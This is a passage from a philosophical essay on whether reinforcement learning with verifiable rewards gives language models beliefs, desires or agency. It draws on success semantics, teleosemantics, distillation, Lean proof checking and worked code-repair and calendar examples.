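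This excludes base models, whose outputs never affected their inputs during training. RLVR seems to meet the requirement, and therefore to turn a base model into an agent.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that RLVR, as usually set up, is really a contextual bandit problem, which gives a reason to doubt that reward can stand in for desire. A contextual bandit problem is like choosing one slot machine from a row, given a clue about which will pay out. In RLVR, the prompt is the clue, and the whole answer, thousands of tokens long, is a single pull. They base this on two features of the setup: each state is just the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward comes at the end and is spread evenly over the tokens. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, GRPO reduces to a form of supervised training on the model's own attempts, which favours those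 that pass and discourages those that fail. In their experiments, this simpler method performed about as well as GRPO on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Countdown, a number puzzle.

Their argument matters here because Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents. The actions of such a system don't change the situation it faces next, so it has no later effects to exploit.

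But describing an answer as a single pull may prove too much, since we could equally describe a robot learning its way through a fixed maze as choosing one long route from a list. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, a method quite close to GRPO, as sufficient for agency. The system plays many complete episodes, averages the reward that followed each action, and comes to prefer actions with higher averages. It needs no representation of where its actions lead. Likewise, GRPO makes an early token more probable if attempts that contain it pass more often, and they may pass more often partly because of what the token leads the model to write next. The supervised method of Samineni and colleagues keeps this feature, because it also selects among complete attempts by how they turned out. Its success therefore does not show that instrumental value plays no part.

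The robot still differs from a model reasoning alone, because the robot's inputs depend partly on the walls, whereas everything the model reads after the prompt is its own writing. Butlin also denies that a translation program becomes an agent by comparing several whole sentences before it outputs the best one, because it does not choose the sentence for its effect on later inputs. So a chain of reasoning meets his condition if each token counts as an output, and probably fails it if only the complete answer does. According to the slides, Butlin treats each token as an output in his 2024 paper. He accepts there that chatbots trained on human feedback are sensitive to instrumental value at that level, although they are trained on single replies, not whole conversations.

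The case is easier to make for tasks with tools, because the model also has to deal with results it did not write. Deleting the wrong file early can ruin an attempt, so a model that learns to check before deleting has clearly learned something instrumental.

Butlin holds that agents have goals, and that a model with fixed parameters remains an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. This avoids the difficulty about release. But he distinguishes goals in this sense from goals that someone has in mind. The goal of a model trained by RLVR would be something like passing checks, and would stay the same from one task to the next. Such a goal gives the model's actions a standard of success but does not provide the varied desires that Whyte's principle needs.

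### Reinforced reactions

Calling a trained model an agent can suggest more than anyone has shown. Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, points out that researchers called any product of reinforcement learning an agent long before deep learning, and not because they had found that such training produces planning. He prefers "policy", which means a mapping from inputs to probabilities over outputs. A policy might work by planning towards a goal, but researchers have to check this for each policy.

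Turner considers several reasons for thinking that reinforcement learning in particular produces agents: it works well on tasks that seem to need autonomy, such as video games and robotics; it can reinforce behaviour that people could not demonstrate themselves; and a policy's behaviour affects the data it later trains on. He finds none of these reasons strong, but he still leans towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities from pretraining to pursue goals.

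One commenter on the post describes many trained policies as bundles of reactions to situations. Another thinks goals are more likely than this description suggests. The next-token loss corrects a model at every token, which leaves little room for anything not immediately useful. A reward at the end of a long attempt gives much less information about each step, which leaves more room for training to form a general goal that guides the steps.

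DeepSeek-R1-Zero tends to write "wait" and check its work. It might be trying to get the right answer, or the updates might simply have made "wait" more probable after certain kinds of working. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, draws this distinction for agents in general. Under habitual control, a system learns which actions are valuable in which situations, while under goal-directed control, it works out what to do by representing the value of outcomes and how actions lead to them. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. GRPO doesn't give a language model a separate component for searching ahead, so if the model does anything similar, it must have learned to do so within its ordinary processing.

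If "wait" is only a reaction, it can still count as an action on Butlin's account, because its instrumental value explains why training made it common. But Whyte's principle would hardly apply, because a simple reaction does not combine with different desires to produce different behaviour.

Ramsey's chicken, however, may have had only a reaction, which he was willing to call a belief because of the condition under which it was useful. Checking one's work is useful if it contains a mistake, and otherwise only uses up tokens. By Ramsey's standard, a model that writes "wait" and starts checking might already believe, in the same sense as the chicken, that it has made a mistake. Reward can serve as the measure of usefulness here without the model wanting anything, although a failed attempt does the model no harm comparable to the chicken's illness.

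## Whether belief depends on present dispositions or on training history

Ramsey's chicken avoids certain caterpillars because they once made it ill, but Ramsey defined its belief only by the condition under which avoiding them is useful. By that definition, a chicken that hatched with the same habit through a chance mutation, and had never met a caterpillar, would have the same belief. Many later philosophers would say it has none, because nothing in its past, or in its ancestors' past, connects the habit with poison. The disagreement matters for RLVR because RLVR both changes what a model is disposed to do and gives it a history of successes and failures.

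### Two readings of success semantics

On the dispositional reading, the content of a state depends only on what the state would now lead the system to do. The state represents that p if p is the condition under which those actions would succeed. Whyte's principle is dispositional in this sense, because it refers to the actions a belief would cause and not to the belief's origin. On this reading, RLVR affects a model's beliefs only by changing how the model is disposed to act, so a model that acquired the same dispositions from pretraining alone would have the same beliefs.

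On the historical reading, a state's content depends on which past successes caused the system to keep or strengthen it. The state represents that p if the fact that p explains why acting on the state worked, and therefore why the system still has it. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic because they explain content by purpose. Ruth Millikan worked out a theory of this kind in 1984, and David Papineau applied the idea to beliefs and desires. For Papineau, a desire is for the result that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it prompts will achieve such results. Selection history determines what a desire is for, so Papineau can define desires without mentioning beliefs and avoid the circularity Whyte struggled with.

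The historical reading has a well-known problem. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman would greet Davidson's friends and find the way to his house, yet on the historical reading he would have no beliefs about either, because none of his states has ever helped him before. The philosopher Rosa Cao notes that such theories fit poorly with many people's intuitions about Swampman. They also fit poorly with the practice of psychologists and neuroscientists, who posit representations freely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) softens this conclusion by allowing Swampman's states to acquire content once he begins to learn from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure.

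The dispositional reading needs a standard of success that applies now, but a model with fixed parameters has no obvious welfare to provide one. The best candidate is probably the goal stated in the prompt, but that goal belongs to the user. The historical reading takes its standard from what training reinforced, which is often easier to establish for a language model than what would be good for it.

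### Shea's stabilising processes

Philosophers have applied Nicholas Shea's version of the historical reading to language models more directly than other versions. On Williams's account of it, an outcome counts as a success for a system if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. Shea calls this stabilisation. Williams lists three processes that can cause it, and finding food illustrates all three. Animals that find food leave more offspring, so natural selection spreads their habits. They also live longer, so their habits last longer. And animals that learn from feedback repeat whatever led them to food.

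This definition of success can be quite precise. A frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past. Frogs have kept this habit because many of those things were nutritious, and their colour and size did not help frogs survive. A frog that catches a small black pellet with no food value has therefore failed.

Learning from feedback closely fits RLVR, where a model repeats successful kinds of attempt partly because earlier ones passed the check. Natural selection hardly applies, since language models do not reproduce. Answering well also does not keep a model in existence, except in the loose sense that developers keep the versions they like.

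Shea also counts deliberate design as a source of functions, alongside the three stabilising processes. He developed his account for the simpler states that cognitive science posits inside people and animals, and he expects beliefs to need their own theory. A model could therefore meet his conditions for having states with content and still have no beliefs.

### Warsaw after the move

In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and a model that hasn't been retrained still answers "Warsaw". Whether that is an error depends on whether the model's task is to name the capital or to give the most likely next word. Both descriptions of the task fit everything the model does, so we can't tell from its behaviour before the move which is right.

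Williams decides between them by looking at how the model was trained. Answering "Warsaw" is a success for a purely pretrained model but an error for one that developers later trained with human feedback, because raters marked down false answers for being false. The two models could nonetheless give this answer with the same confidence.

Williams does not discuss checks by a program, but we can extend the case to include them. Suppose developers used RLVR to train a model on a geography quiz, with an answer key compiled before the move. Training reinforced "Warsaw" because it matched the key. Naming the capital and matching the key are then rival descriptions of the task. If the task was to match the key, "Warsaw" remains a success until somebody corrects the entry.

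The compilers would have written "Kraków" if Kraków had been the capital, but so would most other writers. If that makes RLVR a form of selection for truth, it makes pretraining one too. RLVR differs from pretraining here because people who compile an answer key try to keep out mistakes, however common, and regard a false entry as a fault. This seems enough to make the RLVR-trained model's "Warsaw" an error, but only because of what the compilers were trying to do.

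On the dispositional reading, what a model believes depends on its present dispositions, not its training history. Suppose Poland's capital and parliament have moved from Warsaw, and a user asks the model to arrange a visit to the parliament. The model books a train to Warsaw, and the trip fails. If the state behind the booking leads to success across many such requests only when Warsaw is the capital, that state is a false belief that Warsaw is the capital. A base model connected to the same booking system would have the same false belief if it behaved the same way.

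Knowing a model's task doesn't tell us what its internal states represent. A pretrained model may use real geography to predict text, and a reward-trained model may succeed using only associations between words. English text often mentions Australia together with Sydney, and Nigeria together with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal states to fit either the true capitals or these common pairs, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a pretrained model, and more true answers for a model whose training selected for truth.

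Williams describes two experiments that come close to this. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to their internal state. Adding the same vector in other contexts could turn "China" into "Beijing" or "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. When Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed models' internal states away from the values that corresponded to a city's true coordinates, the models became worse at naming the city's country, which is some evidence that they used a spatial representation. But both models had only pretraining, so on Williams's view the right measure was the probability of their answers, not their truth. The experiment also did not compare real geography with the statistics of words.

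### Selection for carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the fullest argument that further training can connect a model's states with the world. They start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so it is hard to see how the learner could ever find out what any of them refers to. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

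The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire, because carrying that information is not its function.

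Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the condition about information through their training text. People who have seen fires write about fire, and the patterns in what they write depend partly on what fires are like. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, which they know about only from other people.

Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning for accuracy, usually with human feedback, as the source of selection. The model's immediate function is still to produce the next token, but it also acquires the function of producing true answers. They argue that states that help a model give true answers persist through training because the information they carry matters to success. A model that often invents facts can still have states with this function, just as a prey animal can represent predators even though most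 of its alarms are false.

They argue more tentatively that pretraining may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that corresponded to the position on the board. When the researchers changed one of these states to correspond to a different owner for a tile, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But the legal moves in Othello depend on the position, so a model can hardly predict moves without tracking the board. Text about Poland can become false without becoming any less typical, so the example is weak evidence that pretraining selects for truth about Poland.

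RLVR changes their main argument because a program does the selecting. People's opinions enter only earlier, when they write the answer key or the tests. A rater may reward a false answer for its confident tone, but tone doesn't affect a program that compares final answers. To that extent, the program selects more strictly for correct answers.

The program also can't detect flawed working that a rater might notice, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) points out that a model rewarded for outcomes gets the reward for a correct answer even when it guessed. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that training kept a state because of the information it carried. No single reward establishes this, but lucky guesses average out over many varied problems, so the training run as a whole can still meet the condition.

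Coelho Mollo and Millière also restrict their claim to the domains in which fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. RLVR covers only what a program can check, so a run on fractions and code would give a model's states functions related to fractions and code. It would not give functions to the model's states about Poland unless those states happened to help with the problems. The states that RLVR does select may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track whatever features matter for prediction or reward, and that these features may divide up the world quite differently.

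Like Shea, they do not claim to have shown that a model has beliefs. They argue that its states are about the world and that this does not require a mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise examine internal representations and dispositions to act as separate matters. One could therefore combine the two readings by saying that training history determines what a state is about and present dispositions determine whether it works as a belief.

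### Whether the selection is borrowed

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that fine-tuning selects a language model for satisfying human raters who are in contact with the world, without giving the model any contact of its own. The frog that has the states also catches the flies and goes hungry when it misses, whereas the model receives only a number that expresses the raters' judgement of a text.

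He illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of words changes with their lives, and "outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum. The model will keep suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

I don't think the delay itself shows that the model's states lack content. A frog moved to a place where all the small flying things were pellets would keep snapping at them. On the historical reading, the frog would be making mistakes, and only a state with content can be mistaken. The Mars model's states might likewise have content and be wrong about Mars.

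Cojocariu has a stronger point about the present connection between a state and the thing it represents. The frog's detector fires because a fly is there, and stops when the fly goes. A model that answers from memory has no such connection with Martian air. However, an agent that learns by RLVR in a software environment has one with the program it is working on. It runs the program and reads the error message, and if someone removes the bug, the message no longer appears. Its reward then depends on what the repaired program does. The agent is itself affected by the results of its actions, and nobody has to judge each attempt.

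Cojocariu would still object that the agent has nothing at stake, because he ties the purposes that matter to an organism's survival. But that requirement would also exclude much human learning, such as the way a chess player's grasp of the game improves through wins and losses that threaten nobody's life. Cojocariu accepts that Shea's extension of the theory from natural selection to learning makes it plausible at first sight to apply the theory to language models. Once we allow learning from feedback, what matters is what the feedback depends on, and in the software case it depends largely on what happens when a computer runs the code.

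The reply fails when the check is an answer key, because someone else worked out the answers. The reward then gives the model only indirect contact with arithmetic, as a rater's judgment would. The contact may even be poorer than with a rater, who could reconsider after seeing a good argument for a different answer. Tests for code fall between direct and indirect contact, because a computer runs the program but a person usually decided what the output should be.

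Defenders of the model could accept that the contact is borrowed and deny that this matters, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do for uranium. They could argue that a pupil who learns fractions from the answers at the back of a textbook ends up with beliefs about fractions. That seems right about reference. But the pupil also shares out cakes and measures planks, and finds out when the fractions are wrong. Success semantics explains content by the success of the believer's own actions, so the case for belief is weaker for a model whose only successes are matches with an answer key than it is for the pupil.

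### Distillation

The two readings differ most clearly over distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another. A teacher model already trained with RLVR writes out its reasoning on many problems, and developers train a student model on these transcripts with the ordinary next-token loss. The student learns ways of reasoning that reward shaped in the teacher, but no check ever scores the student's own attempts.

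DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, performed better than the original developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In 2025 DeepSeek also compared distillation with direct reward training on a 32-billion-parameter base model, and the distilled version did better at mathematics and coding. The comparison favours distillation somewhat, because the student learned from a far larger teacher that had already undergone expensive training. Still, it shows that a model can acquire a great deal of skill at tasks with checkable answers without being trained on rewards itself.

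We can see what each reading implies by imagining a student that behaves exactly like a reward-trained model on every input. Both are repairing a program, and each changes a line because of a state we would naturally call the belief that the line rounds a number too early.

On the dispositional reading, the reward-trained model and the student must have the same beliefs. The state in each model leads to the same edits, and those edits succeed under the same condition, which is that the line rounds too early. If that is enough for belief in the reward-trained model, it is also enough in the student.

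A strict historical reading distinguishes the reward-trained model from the student. Training strengthened the state in the reward-trained model because edits based on such states made the tests pass. It strengthened the student's state because that state helped to predict the teacher's text, and the student would have learned a useless edit if the teacher had written one. On this reading, the reward-trained model represents something about the program, while the student represents only something about the teacher's text. In Williams's case, a teacher that had learned capitals by reward would be wrong to output "Warsaw" after the move, but its student would still be right about the teacher's output.

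Coelho Mollo and Millière's revised paper includes an even more extreme case, a "Swamp LLM" with the same parameters as a trained model but a different history. If its parameters arose by chance, it fails the selection condition, however well it performs.

Defenders of the historical reading can try to argue that the student may inherit beliefs from the reward-trained model. When a company copies such a model to another server, the copy presumably keeps whatever beliefs the original had, much as a young frog's detector owes its function to flies its ancestors caught. But distillation trains the student on the model's text instead of copying its parameters. The student may produce the same words through quite different internal states, and then it is unclear whether those states inherit anything.

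Filtering the transcripts would help a little, because if developers keep only transcripts whose answers pass, the check is part of the reason the student has the states it has. DeepSeek used rejection sampling in making R1, which means generating many attempts and keeping only the good ones. But developers filter the teacher's attempts before the student learns from them, so the student is still not learning from the results of its own actions. Shea's fourth source of functions, deliberate design, would cover the student more easily, because its developers chose the transcripts to get correct answers. But developers could have the same aim when they choose text for pretraining, so if design is enough, RLVR has no special importance.

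The historical reading gives an even odder result under GRPO, where a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Suppose developers now put the finished student through RLVR, and it passes on every attempt. It has succeeded thousands of times under a real check, but none of those successes has strengthened its states. A worse student that failed half the time would acquire the right history, because its mix of passes and failures would let training strengthen the states behind the passes. One could answer that the check keeps the good student's states in place, since it would have corrected them if they had started to fail. But this answer relies on what training would have done, so the reading is no longer purely historical.

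Real models rarely have a simple training history. DeepSeek-R1 was first trained to imitate thousands of example conversations, then went through reinforcement learning, then was trained to imitate filtered transcripts, and then went through another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, the last 400 of which included rewards based on human preferences. To apply the historical reading, we would have to find out which of these stages strengthened a particular state and why. This practical difficulty doesn't refute the historical reading, but it makes that reading much harder to test than the dispositional one.

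Interpretationists would regard most of this history as irrelevant. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define their view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The reward-trained model, its student and the Swamp LLM would therefore all have the same beliefs, as on the dispositional reading. But an interpretationist can judge the pattern of behaviour as a whole, without finding a particular internal state behind each belief. A base model could have beliefs too, and so could Ramsey's chicken, since Lederman and Mahowald stress that the view allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes. On this view, RLVR would contribute to belief only by making a model's behaviour easier to explain by its beliefs and desires, for instance by making it pursue a stated goal more consistently. Experiments on whether models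 act in line with the beliefs they state would then be direct evidence about belief.

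## What checked answers, executed code and completed tasks can fix

Both the dispositional and the historical reading make content depend on success, and in RLVR the check determines what counts as success. An answer key, a test suite and an inspection of a calendar require quite different things to be true of the world, so they could give content to quite different internal states.

### Mathematical answers and necessary truths

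A model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct if it matches a correct reference answer. We might expect this to give content to mathematical beliefs, such as the belief that 17 is prime.

The difficulty is that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning that they hold in every possible situation. Whyte's principle identifies a belief's truth condition with the set of situations in which the actions it leads to would succeed. Suppose a model believes that 17 is prime and therefore answers "yes" when someone asks. There is no possible situation in which 17 is not prime, so, leaving aside obstacles such as a power cut, the answer is right in all of them. Answering "yes" about 19 is right in all of them too. If W is the set of all possible situations and T(B) is the truth condition of a belief B, then

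T(17 is prime) = W = T(19 is prime)

The two beliefs lead to answers to different questions, but the principle distinguishes beliefs only by when the resulting actions succeed, so it can't separate these two. It also assigns the same empty truth condition to the false beliefs that 51 is prime and that 57 is prime.

One response is to exclude mathematics. Rumfitt (2016), in *Tempered Pragmatism*, discusses a version of success semantics by D. H. Mellor that covers only contingent beliefs, which are true in some possible situations and false in others. This restriction would be awkward for RLVR, because mathematics is one of its main subjects.

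Robert Stalnaker, whose definition of belief is close to Whyte's, suggested instead that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, defends this view with the example of Ola, who doesn't know that 5,801 is prime. The fact Ola doesn't know is that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a truth. That fact is contingent, because people could have used the numeral for another number. If "17" had meant eighteen, "17 is prime" would have been false and "19 is prime" would still have been true, so on this view the belief that 17 is prime and the belief that 19 is prime have different truth conditions.

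The proposal suits RLVR, in which the model writes symbols and a program compares them. The belief it describes is about whether a sentence is true, unlike the pretrained model's states, which were about what writers tend to write.

However, the view still attributes too much knowledge. Suppose Ola knows that the axioms of arithmetic are true and that anything derivable from them is true. Necessarily, "5,801 is prime" is derivable from the axioms, so the sentence is true in every situation compatible with what she knows. On Stalnaker's account, she already knows that it is true, and the same goes for every other theorem.

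Soysal responds by adding a computational requirement. To know that a sentence is true, Ola must also have a method that reliably serves her desires in tasks involving that sentence, within some limit on time or effort. The method must be reliable across a class of sentences. For example, someone might correctly call 90 composite because it ends in an even digit, but have no method that works for 91.

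RLVR trains something like this ability, since it rewards correct answers across many problems within a maximum length. The requirement oddly makes knowledge depend on the token limit, though. If a model needs 20,000 tokens to establish that 5,801 is prime, it lacks the knowledge under a limit of 10,000 tokens and has it under a limit of 30,000, with no change in its parameters. Perhaps we can accept this, as we wouldn't say that a person knows an answer she would need months to work out. A more serious problem for success semantics is that it now relies much more on the tasks associated with a sentence to distinguish beliefs, and less on the conditions for success.

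Treating the belief as being about a procedure instead of a sentence doesn't help by itself, because it is just as necessary that 17 leaves a remainder when divided by 2, 3 or 4 as it is that 17 is prime. The only contingent fact is what happens when a particular person or machine does the division.

### States that follow the prompt

A more promising reply appeals to states that track something about the model's current problem. Suppose a model is simplifying fractions with a numerator of 7, and has a state that leads it to cancel the 7. This works for 7/91, which equals 1/13, but not for 7/93. The action succeeds if and only if the denominator in the prompt is divisible by 7. Whether it is divisible is contingent, because the prompt could have contained a different number.

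Training on many such fractions would rule out other contents. If the state represented only that the number was odd, cancelling would fail on 7/93, and if it represented that the number ended in 1, cancelling would fail on 7/81. We can also explain why a model that enters the state on reading 7/93 is mistaken: it misrepresents the number it was given, even though 93 is not divisible by 7 in any possible situation.

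Success still can't distinguish between conditions that necessarily occur together. A number is divisible by 7 exactly when subtracting twice its last digit from the number formed by its other digits gives a multiple of 7, as with 91, where 9 − 2 = 7. We couldn't tell from any fraction of successes whether the state represents divisibility or the result of this test. The reply also applies only to facts about the prompt's contents. Changing the prompt can't make a general theorem false, though a model may rely on that theorem in every proof it writes.

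### Proof checkers

Some checks examine every step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion in the middle of a proof can make the whole argument unsound, even if the later steps are locally valid. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that final-answer rewards hide flawed reasoning, and that scoring the whole argument against a problem-specific rubric worked better in training.

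Scoring the argument doesn't always help. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), a run that used a language model to give partial credit for preliminary steps reached 31 per cent accuracy, while a run that rewarded only the final answer reached 34 per cent. The quality of the judging model probably matters a good deal, and using one makes the reward depend on a judgement again.

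The proof assistant Lean checks proofs by fixed rules rather than by opinion. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and gives instructions, called tactics, that reduce the goal to simpler goals until none remain. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a small example, a proof that if a = b then b = a. Lean's record of the proof initially contains the numbers a and b, the hypothesis a = b, and the goal b = a. A tactic that uses the hypothesis in reverse proves the goal. Lean then turns the tactics into a complete formal proof, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks it.

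An answer passes if it matches the key, but a proof passes only if every step follows from what came before and the steps together establish the theorem. A model therefore can't earn the reward for a proof by guessing the result or by making two errors that cancel out. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the person who posed the problem meant.

Lean could most easily give content to internal states that track the current stage of a proof. For example, using a hypothesis in reverse works if the hypothesis is a = b, but would fail if it were a = c. The available hypotheses vary between proofs and between steps, so a state that guides the choice of tactic can represent something contingent. The theorem itself is a necessary truth, however, and Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't distinguish believing that theorem from believing another.

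Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also use Lean to reward single steps. If a proof of five tactics fails at the third, the first two receive one score and the last three another, because everything after an error builds on an invalid step. The training program adds each tactic's score to the usual advantage for the whole attempt, but only at the tactic's first token. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter prover went from solving 56.7 per cent of the problems in the MiniF2F benchmark within 64 attempts to 59.2 per cent. Its score on another benchmark, ProofNet, hardly changed. The score for a single step measures only whether the step is valid, and a tactic that Lean accepts may still contribute nothing to the proof.

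### A bug fix

Code passes its tests if the program really does behave as they require.

Suppose a function is meant to average the numbers in a line of text. It splits the line at the commas, adds up the numbers and divides by the number of pieces. It returns 15 instead of 20 for the line "10,20,30," because the comma at the end creates a fourth, empty piece, so the function divides by 4 instead of 3.

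A model repairing the function might have an internal state that represents n as 4. That state leads the model to edit the function so that it doesn't count empty pieces. If the model had represented n as 3, it would have looked for a mistake in the total. The edited function divides 60 by 3 and returns 20, so the test passes. The edit works because n was 4, which is the kind of connection between a state and success that the theory requires.

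One test leaves the content of the model's state fairly open. An edit that always subtracts 1 from n would also pass, so the state behind it might represent only that n is one too high. That edit would fail a second test, on "10,20,30" without the final comma, because the function would divide 60 by 2 and return 30. More tests narrow down the content, much as Anna's further desires narrowed down what she believed about her jar.

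The problem of necessary truths is less troublesome for executed code. What a given program does with a given input may be as fixed as arithmetic, but which program the file contains is contingent. The value of a variable such as n also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about code, records the values of all variables while a program runs and uses them to mark models' answers about intermediate steps.

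It is harder to establish whether models have internal states of this kind. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's internal states. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applies probes to agents as they edit programs over many steps, and retrains the probes on shuffled labels to check that they aren't just learning the task themselves.

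*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could recover a variable's final value from four code models. The probes did well compared with guessing from the whole vocabulary, but they were only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as choosing at random among the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31 per cent of the time. They may therefore have detected only which values were in the prompt. A case like the averaging function would be a better test, because the number 4 appears nowhere in the code or the input.

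Success semantics requires a state that affects what the model does, so even an accurate probe would not be enough. As *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes, an outside classifier may extract an answer that the rest of the model's computation can't use.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a more suitable method, which it compares to debugging. A programmer can pause a program on two different inputs, copy a variable's value from one run into the other, and see whether the result changes accordingly. The method finds the part of a language model's internal state that seems to control the verdict on whether code is correct, and swaps that part between two inputs. For the averaging function, one could copy in the corresponding part from a run where n is 3 and see whether the model stops changing the counting and checks the total instead.

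### A task that changes what the model sees

In a longer task, an agent in a simulated office might have to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday morning, book a call with a supplier that same morning, and leave everything else alone. The calendar shows Friday is free at 10 and 11. The agent moves the meeting to 10. When it opens the calendar again, 10 is no longer free, so it books the call for 11. A program then confirms that both entries are on Friday morning, they don't overlap, and the other entries are unchanged.

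The state that leads the agent to put the meeting at 10 works only if that hour is free. If the state persisted after the agent moved the meeting, the agent would put the call at 10 too and fail. To pass regularly, the agent needs a state that changes with the calendar, including after the agent's own changes. In other versions of the task, 10 is already taken, so training can favour attempts in which the state and the calendar agree.

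The agent might pass more simply, by trying one hour after another until the software stops reporting a conflict. The state that controls its behaviour would then represent the latest message and need not represent the calendar. Designers could tell these strategies apart by using software that accepts overlapping entries without reporting a conflict.

A simulated office seems to give the agent something to have beliefs about. Nobody will attend the budget meeting, and the supplier doesn't exist, but the calendar entries exist as records in a computer's memory. The agent can change them, and they stay as they are if it is wrong about them. This seems enough for one of the agent's states to represent, truly or falsely, that there is no entry at 10.

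This doesn't seem enough for the state to represent that people are free at 10. If developers connect the agent to a real company's calendar, its success will depend on people as well as records. On the dispositional reading, its state might then also represent people's time without further training. On the historical reading, the reward in the simulation selected the state only for its connection with the entries. A pilot who trains in a simulator learns about aircraft, but she already had beliefs about them. Whether pretraining gives a model a comparable start is part of the dispute.

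Code needs no such extension, because an isolated copy of a program is still a program and actually runs. For beliefs about software, a digital environment is the relevant part of the world.

### The objection from ignorance

The bug fix depended on several states, though so far we have treated each success as if it depended on one. The agent also had to be right about which file to edit and how to run the tests. Rumfitt's discussion of Mellor includes a similar case, in which a man walks to a pub for a cider because he believes that it is open and that it has cider. He gets his cider only if both beliefs are true, so we can't tell from this one success which belief has which content.

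Mellor replies that the two beliefs lead to different actions on other occasions. If the man wanted a beer, believing that the pub was open would still help send him there, but believing that it had cider would not. Nanay compares this standard reply to solving simultaneous equations. A belief combines with other mental states to produce many actions, and its content is what it contributes to the success of all of them.

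In 1994 Robert Brandom raised the harder problem that ignorance can make an action fail as easily as error can. In an example Dokic and Engel use, someone reaches for a glass of water without knowing that it is glued to the table. She never considered whether the glass was loose, so she has no false belief about it. All her beliefs may be true, and she still fails to get a drink. True beliefs therefore don't guarantee success unless they rule out every possible obstacle.

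Whyte proposed that people who act have a general belief that nothing will get in the way. Brandom objected that this makes the principle trivial. If I believe that the action will succeed provided my other beliefs are true, then the truth of all my beliefs guarantees success, whatever the others are about. Nanay adds that people often act when they think they have only some chance of succeeding, so they don't need such a belief to be motivated.

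Mellor tried to set obstacles aside by saying that a belief's truth is enough for success "in its circumstances". Rumfitt argues that the claim is empty if the phrase means only the circumstances in which the action works. If it means those in which the belief and desire are enough to make a man go to the pub, the claim is false, because he might arrive without any money and fail to get what he wants.

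Dokic and Engel defend the principle by comparing action with knowledge. If I see that it is raining, I am in a position to know that my eyes are working, although I didn't have to establish this first. Similarly, they argue, raising a glass puts someone in a position to know that it wasn't glued down. She knows this implicitly, meaning that she would be justified in forming the belief if the question came up. Her beliefs can then cover every obstacle without her thinking of each one beforehand.

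González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that this account works only when the action succeeds. Dokic and Engel can save the principle only if a false belief explains why someone fails to lift a glass that is glued down. But someone who has just failed to lift a glass is not in a position to know, or justified in believing, that nothing was holding it, so the account doesn't supply the false belief.

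He then argues that success semantics would still face a problem even if people did have beliefs ruling out every obstacle. Suppose I believe that the water in a pot is boiling. I can use it to cook fresh pasta, which will fail if the pasta is rotten. I can also use it to set a thermometer to 100°C, which will fail if the water is salty, whatever the state of the pasta. By comparing the two actions, we can remove the pasta and the salt from the content of my belief. But very low air pressure or someone knocking over the pot would spoil both actions. However many actions we compare, they may share some further obstacle, and we would have to count its absence as part of what I believe. The problem is greatest for young children and animals, who can do only a few things with any one belief.

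González de Prado Salas finds the same weakness in two later versions of the theory. Simon Blackburn gives up the claim that truth guarantees success and says that content is what explains success when success isn't accidental. But a bird's success in catching an insect also depends on the state of the atmosphere, and whether an explanation mentions this depends on the interests of the person giving it.

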